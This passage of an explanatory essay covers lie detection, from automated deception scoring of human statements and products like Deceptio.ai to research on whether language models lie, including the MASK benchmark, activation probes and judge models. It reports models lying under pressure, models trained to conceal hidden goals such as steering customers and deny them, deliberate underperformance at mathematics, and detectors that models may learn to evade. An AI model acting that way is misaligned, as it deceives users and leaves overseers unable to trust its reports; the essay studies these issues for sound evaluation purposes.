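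The best evidence on newer models comes from Markowitz and Levine's *Theory-Guided Deception Detection* (2026). They used 700 statements from the three collections in the table and two sets of interviews with students who denied cheating in a trivia game. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Llama 3 and DeepSeek V4 Flash each judged every statement. Each prompt explained one of seven theories of deception, and in half the trials the models also received passages from the theory's main publications.

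The models were correct in 54.6% of their 39,200 verdicts, almost exactly the rate people achieve unaided. The passages made no difference to accuracy. The 54.6% figure overstates the models' ability, because 416 of the 700 statements were true, so calling every statement true would have scored 59%. The models recognised about 61% of the true statements and 45% of the lies, an average of 53%.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 was more accurate than the other three, but it also labeled statements true more often. Some of its lead may therefore come from there being more true statements than false ones.

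The choice of theory had little effect on accuracy but greatly changed how often the models labelled statements false. When the prompt explained Levine's own truth-default theory, according to which most people are honest and believe others by default, the models labelled 88% of the statements true and detected only 13% of the lies. The verifiability approach, another of the seven theories, is based on the idea that honest people give details that others can check. With that theory in the prompt, the models labelled only 32% of the statements true, detecting 78% of the lies but also labelling 61% of the true statements false.

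So the two prompts led to opposite verdicts on at least 56% of the statements. Two police forces could buy the same model, write different instructions and disagree as badly as Anna and Tom did over the bicycle claim. Automation removes disagreement only if everyone uses the same model with the same settings, and even then they may all make the same mistakes.

An older model's results also depended on the situation. In *The (in)efficacy of AI personas in deception detection experiments*, Markowitz and Levine (2025) had Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash judge recordings of people in 12 experiments. It did best when judging statements about people's feelings towards their friends, with 57.7% correct. *Can AI tell when someone's lying?* (Higley, 2025) reports that in one of the experiments the model recognised 85.8% of the lies but only 19.5% of the truths. A police chief who heard only the first figure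 might buy the system, but it would be right 53% of the time if there were equal numbers of truths and lies. Telling the model to judge as an FBI agent or as a student made no meaningful difference.

Earlier models mostly erred in the other direction, by believing too many statements. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) cites findings that early models believed 67% to 99% of statements. It also cites a 2025 comparison in which reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, believed 59.3% of statements on average, while other models believed 71.0%. A model that believes fewer people isn't necessarily better at telling who is lying.

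Velutharambath and colleagues tried to separate lying from being wrong. They asked people to argue for a given claim and to report whether they believed it. A text counted as deceptive if the writer didn't believe the claim, even if the claim was true. Models that had done well on older collections performed near chance on these texts. The language models, including the larger ones, classified most of the texts as honest. They tended to treat factual accuracy and expressions of personal opinion as signs of honesty.

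Arguing for an assigned claim is very different from lying about a crime, so this experiment can't show that statements to police contain no clues. But an investigator should expect the same confusion in those statements, because a guilty man can describe the railway station, the weather and the bicycle rack accurately.

Companies have released stronger models since these tests, but nobody appears to have published a comparable test of them. The newer models may be better at noticing contradictions or comparing a statement with other evidence, which would help an investigator but is a different skill from recognising a lie by its wording.

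### A thousand statements

Suppose a police force uses a program on 1,000 statements, of which 50 are false, and the program is 80% accurate on both truths and lies. None of the newer models was that accurate.

| | False statements | True statements | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged as deceptive | 40 | 190 | 230 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 760 | 770 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The program flags 40 liars and 190 truth tellers, so 83% of the people it flags are honest. A 5% share of false statements is realistic. Spanish police ran 49,702 reports through VeriPol in 2019 and, using the program and other means, concluded that 2,338 (4.7%) were false. The police may have missed some false reports, but 52% of the reports in VeriPol's training data were false.

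The police could raise the threshold to protect honest people. Under the bell-curve assumption, a threshold that flags only 1% of the truth tellers would flag about ten of them and 13 of the 50 liars. That list of suspects is much better, but it leaves out 37 liars. The police can choose a threshold sensibly only if they know roughly how many statements are false and how honest people's scores are distributed.

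Loconte and colleagues found that programs adapt poorly to uneven numbers of truths and lies. When nine in ten statements are of one kind, they estimate that the programs average 83.6% accuracy. Labeling every statement as the more common kind would be 90% accurate.

### Products on sale

Deceptio.ai, a company in St. Petersburg, Florida, launched its program in 2023. The program draws on the work of Mark McClish, a retired deputy US marshal who teaches statement analysis. In FOX 13 News' *Can you tell is someone is lying?* (2023), chief executive Mark Carson called statement analysis "a vetted process" that the FBI uses heavily. The FBI has also bought SCAN training, so its use of a method is poor evidence that the method works.

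The program gives each text a truth score, and the company treats anything below 85% as a sign of deception. TBBW's *St Pete startup has created AI software to detect deception* (2024) mentions two of the program's cues, the phrase "I swear" and a lack of contractions, as in "I do not" for "I don't". Neither is among SCAN's twelve usual criteria, and the second can conflict with one of them. The bicycle owner ended his claim with "I did not sell it", which Tom counted in his favour as a direct denial, but by Deceptio.ai's reasoning the missing contraction counts against him. People also avoid contractions because they are writing to an official or learned English at school.

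The 85% is a threshold, which a hurried buyer could easily mistake for an accuracy rate. Mark Parker, a journalist who reported on the launch, describes the score as a truth probability and quotes Carson's view that anything under 85% signifies intentional deceit. If the score were a probability, 84 of every 100 statements that scored 84% would be true, but the company would treat all 100 as deceptive.

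Carahsoft's *AI-Powered Deception Detection at Scale*, a sales page for government buyers, proposes using Deceptio.ai in interrogations, military recruiting and the continuous vetting of staff with security clearances. It also calls the program a "cognitive engine for militarized humanoids". The page gives no accuracy figure and cites no study, and there appears to be no published test of the program. Vetting staff would be especially difficult because presumably very few cleared employees are spies, so almost everyone the program flagged would be innocent.

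Deceptio.ai also explains its score and suggests follow-up questions, but nobody appears to have compared these with a careful reader's questions.

Less information is available about two other products. CROSStrax's CROSStruth, a tool for fraud and internal investigations, checks pronouns, verb tenses, references to time and the structure of the story, all of which SCAN analysts also examine. Investigators can adjust its sensitivity to suit the case, so one who already suspects someone can turn it up. VeriDecs offers to analyse interrogation transcripts, insurance claims and cases of suspected infidelity, using more than 40 language cues to "evasion, distancing, and emotional leakage". Leakage is the idea that liars involuntarily reveal their feelings, and Markowitz and Levine cite a survey in which deception researchers had a low opinion of this idea. Neither product seems to have a published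 accuracy test.

### What the EU will require

The EU's AI Act classes polygraph-like systems as high-risk, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Spanish National Police Halts Veripol, Its Flagship AI To Detect False Reports*. Annex III of the Act, which lists high-risk uses, covers AI that law enforcement or migration authorities use as "polygraphs or similar tools". A program like VeriPol would probably count as a similar tool. The Act allows such systems but sets conditions for selling and using them.

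The developer will have to use training and test data that are relevant, sufficiently representative and as free of errors as possible. It must also document how the system works, state its accuracy in the instructions and make human oversight possible. VeriPol's developers would have had to justify their labels, and a company that advertised 95% accuracy based on an unpublished survey, as LSI does for SCAN, would need records to show the authorities.

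However, the Act requires only an "appropriate" level of accuracy and sets no minimum. Developers of police lie-detection tools also carry out the required assessment themselves. The rules do not clearly require them to compare the tool with officers who simply read the statement, so a program could meet the requirements without improving on ordinary police work.

These duties were due to apply in August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The new date for the uses in Annex III, including polygraphs, is 2 December 2027.

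An employer who used AI to score job applicants' statements for honesty would probably face similar rules, because Annex III also covers AI that evaluates applicants. In insurance, the annex covers only pricing and risk assessment for life and health policies, so the bicycle insurer could probably score its claims without meeting the high-risk requirements.

People overseeing a lie-detection program may not correct many of its mistakes. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (Monaro, 2026) reports an experiment in which people who could overrule such a program either made its results worse or didn't improve them. They overruled it more often when its confidence was high, especially if it had labelled a statement deceptive. Reluctance to accuse would protect some honest people from a bad program, but a detective who already suspects someone may be less reluctant than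 a volunteer in an experiment.

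## Tests of whether an AI system is honest

Researchers also test whether AI systems lie, meaning whether a language model asserts something it takes to be false. A model that always gives Sydney as the capital of Australia, including to users, is wrong but honest. A model is lying if it answers Canberra whenever someone simply asks, but tells a user Sydney because its instructions reward that answer.

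*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's belief as the answer it gives consistently when it isn't under pressure to answer differently. This definition avoids the disagreement over whether a model can believe anything in the human sense.

The researchers who build these tests don't seem to discuss SCAN, but its failures suggest asking how they know which statements are lies, whether different testers get the same results, whether those results hold for new kinds of lie, and whether something simpler would work as well.

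### How the tests work

MASK has 1,500 examples, each built around a checkable claim, such as the US poverty rate in 2020. The testers ask the model about the claim three times neutrally, and add two indirect questions for yes-or-no questions. If the answers conflict, they record that the model has no belief. They also give it a "pressure prompt", which might ask for a press release on behalf of someone who needs a lower figure. Another model extracts the claim from each reply, and a program compares the claims. A reply under pressure that contradicts the model's belief counts as a lie.

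Of the ten models in the main results table, Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied least, in 26.6% of the examples, and Grok 2 lied most, in 63.0%. In a larger group of 27 models, those trained with more computing power were more accurate but tended to lie more. Much stronger models have since replaced all of these. According to *Replicating the MASK benchmark on the latest frontier models*, which announces an independent replication, few developers of newer models have reported MASK results.

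MASK doesn't count evasion as lying, so a model that evaded every question would get a perfect honesty score. None of the models in the comparison was plainly honest in more than 46% of the examples. SCAN users in the Home Office study could similarly avoid a judgment by calling a hard-to-judge statement inconclusive.

Other tests examine the model's internal activity. A language model processes text as long lists of numbers, called activations, and a probe is a formula that detects a pattern in them. To build a probe, researchers usually give a model the same statements under an instruction to be honest and under an instruction to deceive, record the activations, and fit a formula that separates the two sets. The formula can then score any new answer. Researchers often set the threshold score so that the probe flags about 1% of ordinary answers.

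A second model can also judge whether the tested model lied. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) gave GPT-5.5 Pro transcripts that included the reasoning the tested model had written before answering but omitted any instructions to lie. GPT-5.5 Pro rated its confidence that the model had lied from 0 to 10, and a rating of 8 or more counted as a verdict of lying.

The judge's score is its balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies it catches and the share of honest answers it clears, so guessing scores 0.50. It scored 0.95 or more on many recent models but only 0.53 on Llama 3.3 70B, presumably because that model doesn't write out its reasoning before answering.

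### How testers know that a model lied

SCAN's field studies were weak mainly because nobody could be sure who had lied. AI testers are in a much better position. Unlike a detective with a suspect, they can tell a model to lie, train it to keep a secret, or repeat a question without the model remembering its earlier answers.

Cooney and colleagues trained models to assume that the user was a woman and to deny knowing the user's gender. When a user asked one of these models to translate a sentence about a trip to the bakery into French, it used feminine forms. When the user asked directly, it replied that it had no information about their gender.

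A contradiction between two answers doesn't always prove a lie. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) give other explanations. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice may have acquired a habit, much as an opossum plays dead by instinct. A prompt can also change what the model believes. When the researchers told Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, it maintained this so firmly that they think it no longer believed it was Gemini.

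The third explanation is that the model is playing a part. In one MASK example, the model is a secret service agent hiding a security breach from the president. Gemini 2.5 Pro's reply read like a scene in a novel, opening with "I snap to attention" and describing the agent's unwavering expression. When Smith and colleagues asked it who had probably written prompts like these, it often guessed an AI safety researcher. MASK's designers had tried to avoid obvious role-play, but they may not have succeeded. This objection is more serious than the one that students' lies differ from suspects' lies, because a model that is playing a part isn't lying.

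The labels can also be wrong. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5 to recheck the labels in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* with full information about each case, and about 25% changed. Cooney and colleagues used a model to check an existing collection of answers by Llama 3.3 70B. The model's labels differed for 34% of the answers labeled as lies and 13% of those labeled as honest.

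A model's confession isn't proof either. Cooney and colleagues asked Llama 3.3 70B about four hidden behaviours that nobody had trained into it, such as inventing academic citations. It falsely confessed on 17.5% to 20% of the questions, while two newer Qwen models did so on at most 2.5%.

Both teams also point out a circular problem. To label a statement as a lie, testers need evidence that the model believes something else, and finding that evidence is itself a form of lie detection. A test can therefore include only lies that someone can already detect. SCAN's field studies had a similar gap, since files of solved cases leave out liars nobody caught.

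### Two teams, the same liars

Cooney and colleagues tested detectors on models told to lie and on 13 models trained to lie about a hidden behaviour. The table shows median results for three detectors. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen lie scores higher than a randomly chosen honest answer, so 0.50 is again chance level. Unlike balanced accuracy, AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold.

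| Detector | Balanced accuracy, told to lie | Balanced accuracy, trained to lie | AUROC, told to lie | AUROC, trained to lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the model's answer | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Probe on its reply to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Its yes-or-no replies to 50 unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The two probes still scored the trained lies higher than honest answers fairly often, but the threshold fixed in advance separated the two poorly, so the probes would have been little help to a user who needed a verdict on one answer. The judge model did better, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. However, the researchers had kept only lies that were visible in the model's written reasoning, which the judge could read.

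The results also depend heavily on how researchers get a model to lie. A model instructed to lie may differ from one that lies for its own purposes as much as a student inventing a story differs from a guilty suspect. Testing models trained to lie only partly addresses this problem, because researchers chose the models' secrets.

Four months later, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) got much better results in *Telling FIBS*. They trained larger probes on about 153,000 transcripts and tested them on eight models with hidden goals, seven of which came from Cooney and colleagues. For five of the eight models, the AUROC was between 0.90 and 0.997.

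The second team had built better probes, so this isn't quite like the disagreement between SCAN's raters, who were all using the same method. A poor result for one probe is therefore weak evidence about probes in general. Nobody appears to have repeated the newer study yet.

Hollinsworth and colleagues trained one model to steer business customers towards a fictional cloud company and to deny doing so. Their probe flagged 94% of its false denials to business customers, but only 2% when the model denied the same goal to users of the free version, with whom it behaved normally. The researchers suggest that the probe missed these denials because the model "believes" them when talking to free users.

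That may be right, but such explanations could excuse any miss, just as calling SCAN's marks "hot spots" excuses its false alarms. The researchers did test a similar explanation in another case. Their probe had an AUROC of only 0.63 on a model trained to underperform at mathematics, and they suspected the model wasn't aware of its habit. When they put an example of the behaviour into the conversation, the AUROC rose to 0.93.

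### New kinds of lie

Hopkins and colleagues trained detectors on half of their types of lie and tested them on the other half. The AUROC was 0.95 on the types used in training but only about 0.70 to 0.75 on the new ones. Detectors transferred best between similar types of lie. One trained on models' false claims that they couldn't read pictures made of text characters also worked on models that played chess badly on purpose, but training on factual lies didn't help with role-play.

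Some probes do worse than chance on new material, rating honest answers as more deceptive than lies. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) cites scores of 0.96 to 0.999 for probes tested on one kind of deception they had not been trained on, but average scores of about 0.37 in other settings.

Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, found that the choice of instructions used to create the training examples explained 70.6% of the variation in probes' performance. They recommend a separate probe for each kind of deception instead of a universal one. That would help only if users knew which kind to expect. An analyst would need the same knowledge to choose between SCAN's and CBCA's readings of a memory lapse.

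Detectors can also respond to the wording of a lie rather than to the lie itself. In *The Geometry of Lies*, Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) studied answers to hazardous questions by Llama 3.3 70B. Of the model's 139 lies, 125 were denials of knowledge. Checking whether a reply denied knowledge identified the lies with an AUROC of 0.92, without looking inside the model.

The researchers then compared only lies and honest replies with the same wording, "I do not know the answer." Their main detectors, built by having the model play honest and deceptive characters, did no better than formulas chosen at random on two of the four models. Another detector compared the model's activations on questions the model could answer with those on questions nobody could answer. It distinguished the lies from the honest replies on two models and narrowly on a third.

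A judge model may instead get such cases right by assuming that the other model knows whatever the judge knows. EleutherAI's *Aletheia retrospective* (2026) describes a test in which judges saw 120 trivia questions, all with the same reply from a model that it didn't know the answer. The model did know half of the answers. Three judges scored between 0.66 and 0.76, apparently by relying on this assumption. It works while models learn from much the same texts, but it reveals nothing about a secret that only one model has.

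Al Zami and colleagues also set strict thresholds that flagged only 1% of honest answers. The six detectors they tested this way caught at most 47% of the lies on any model. If 100 of 10,000 answers were lies, a detector with that best result would flag 47 lies and 99 honest answers, so about two thirds of the answers it flagged would be honest.

### Simply asking the model

Smith's Home Office study compared SCAN users with detectives who just read the statements. The equivalent test for a probe is to compare it with asking the model whether it told the truth. Hollinsworth and colleagues measured how likely the model was to answer "yes" or "no" to "Did you respond truthfully?" For the eight models with hidden goals, this gave a median AUROC of 0.913, compared with 0.908 for their probe. In another test, which pressed models to change an answer they believed, the probe did better than the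 question on three of the smaller models.

Hopkins and colleagues also found that large models given only a simple prompt often beat the team's trained detectors. One, Qwen3-235B, scored 0.98 to 0.99.

The more complicated methods did poorly in these tests, but that may be due more to the models tested than to the methods. Smith and colleagues note that models trained to lie often confess when asked, and they don't expect this of more capable models that deceive on purpose. Probes might be more useful on those models, but nobody has one to test them on.

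According to *Avoiding AI Deception*, using a lie detector to train a model may make the model honest or teach it to evade the detector. A suspect could similarly beat SCAN by learning its criteria, but developers can teach a model to evade a detector by accident.

### Attempts to prove the tests wrong

The biggest difference between AI honesty research and SCAN is how easily other people can challenge the results. In 2025 Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that their probe caught at least 96% of lies while flagging 1% of ordinary answers, and they released their code. Cooney and colleagues found that the code set the threshold differently from how the paper described. When they corrected this, the probe caught 73.2% of the lies in one of the original tests. Nobody can check LSI's "above 95%" figure like this, because Sapir hasn't published his data.

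In the summer 2026 contest described in Cadenza Labs' *Aletheia's Quest* (2026), nine independent teams created the lies. Competitors had to make their code public and submit their detectors without seeing the final test sets. A test like this would suit SCAN well, since LSI could send its best analysts to judge statements that someone else had collected.

Nineteen teams, including one from the research group EleutherAI, entered detectors. The organisers' own judge model scored 0.96 on one practice set but only 0.56 on the other, so a team that had seen only the first set would have thought the problem nearly solved. After the contest, EleutherAI tried five of its probes on a wider range of lies, and each did worse than chance on at least one set.

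The EleutherAI team also questioned the organisers' definition, under which a model lies if it states something it believes to be false. In one example from Liars' Bench, the collection on which the definition is based, a model first explains that Ankara is in Turkey, then says it will give a deceptive answer and places the city in Luxembourg. This counts as a lie under the definition, although it could hardly mislead anyone.

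### Who tests the models and who pays

Much of the criticism comes from organisations that would benefit if the tests worked. Smith and colleagues work at Google DeepMind, two of Hopkins's co-authors work at Anthropic, and Cooney and colleagues work at the UK government's AI Security Institute. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, paid for the study by Hollinsworth and colleagues, and Schmidt Sciences and Amazon Web Services supported the contest.

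Most of these studies used models that anyone can download. Outsiders can question the leading companies' models but can't read their activations without permission, so the public depends on the developers and the evaluators they give access to. OpenAI says in *Strengthening safety with external testing* that outside teams tested GPT-5 for risks including deception and scheming. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists an assessment of strategic deception in GPT-5.6, published with the model in July 2026.

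OpenAI and Anthropic have also tested each other's models. VentureBeat's *OpenAI-Anthropic cross-tests expose jailbreak and misuse risks* quotes Anthropic as saying that no single team can explore all the ways of designing such tests. Two teams could reach different verdicts on the same model just by choosing different scenarios, so there is good reason to have several evaluators.

Companies also have some control over what evaluators publish. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR, a nonprofit evaluator, access to their most capable internal models. The companies had to approve any non-public information in the report. METR stated that nothing left out was important to its conclusions, except where it said otherwise. Readers have to rely on that statement to know whether anything important is missing.

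In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff had access similar to its own employees'. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. The company's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

In November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The four organizations publish independently within an agreed scope, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Evaluators who need a company's permission to do their work have a reason to stay on good terms with it, regardless of who pays them.

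It is unclear whether anyone sells honesty ratings or certificates for AI models. The main research tools are free. Ren and colleagues have published 1,000 of MASK's examples and kept back 500 to detect models that have merely learned the public ones. Hollinsworth and colleagues have released their data and probes.

A developer could still use a test score as a credential, as a SCAN graduate might use the certificate with the gold seal. Smith and colleagues report that xAI, which makes Grok, uses MASK in its risk management framework. A low lie rate on MASK shows that a model seldom contradicts its own answers under the kind of pressure the test applies, but the model might still lie in situations the test doesn't cover.
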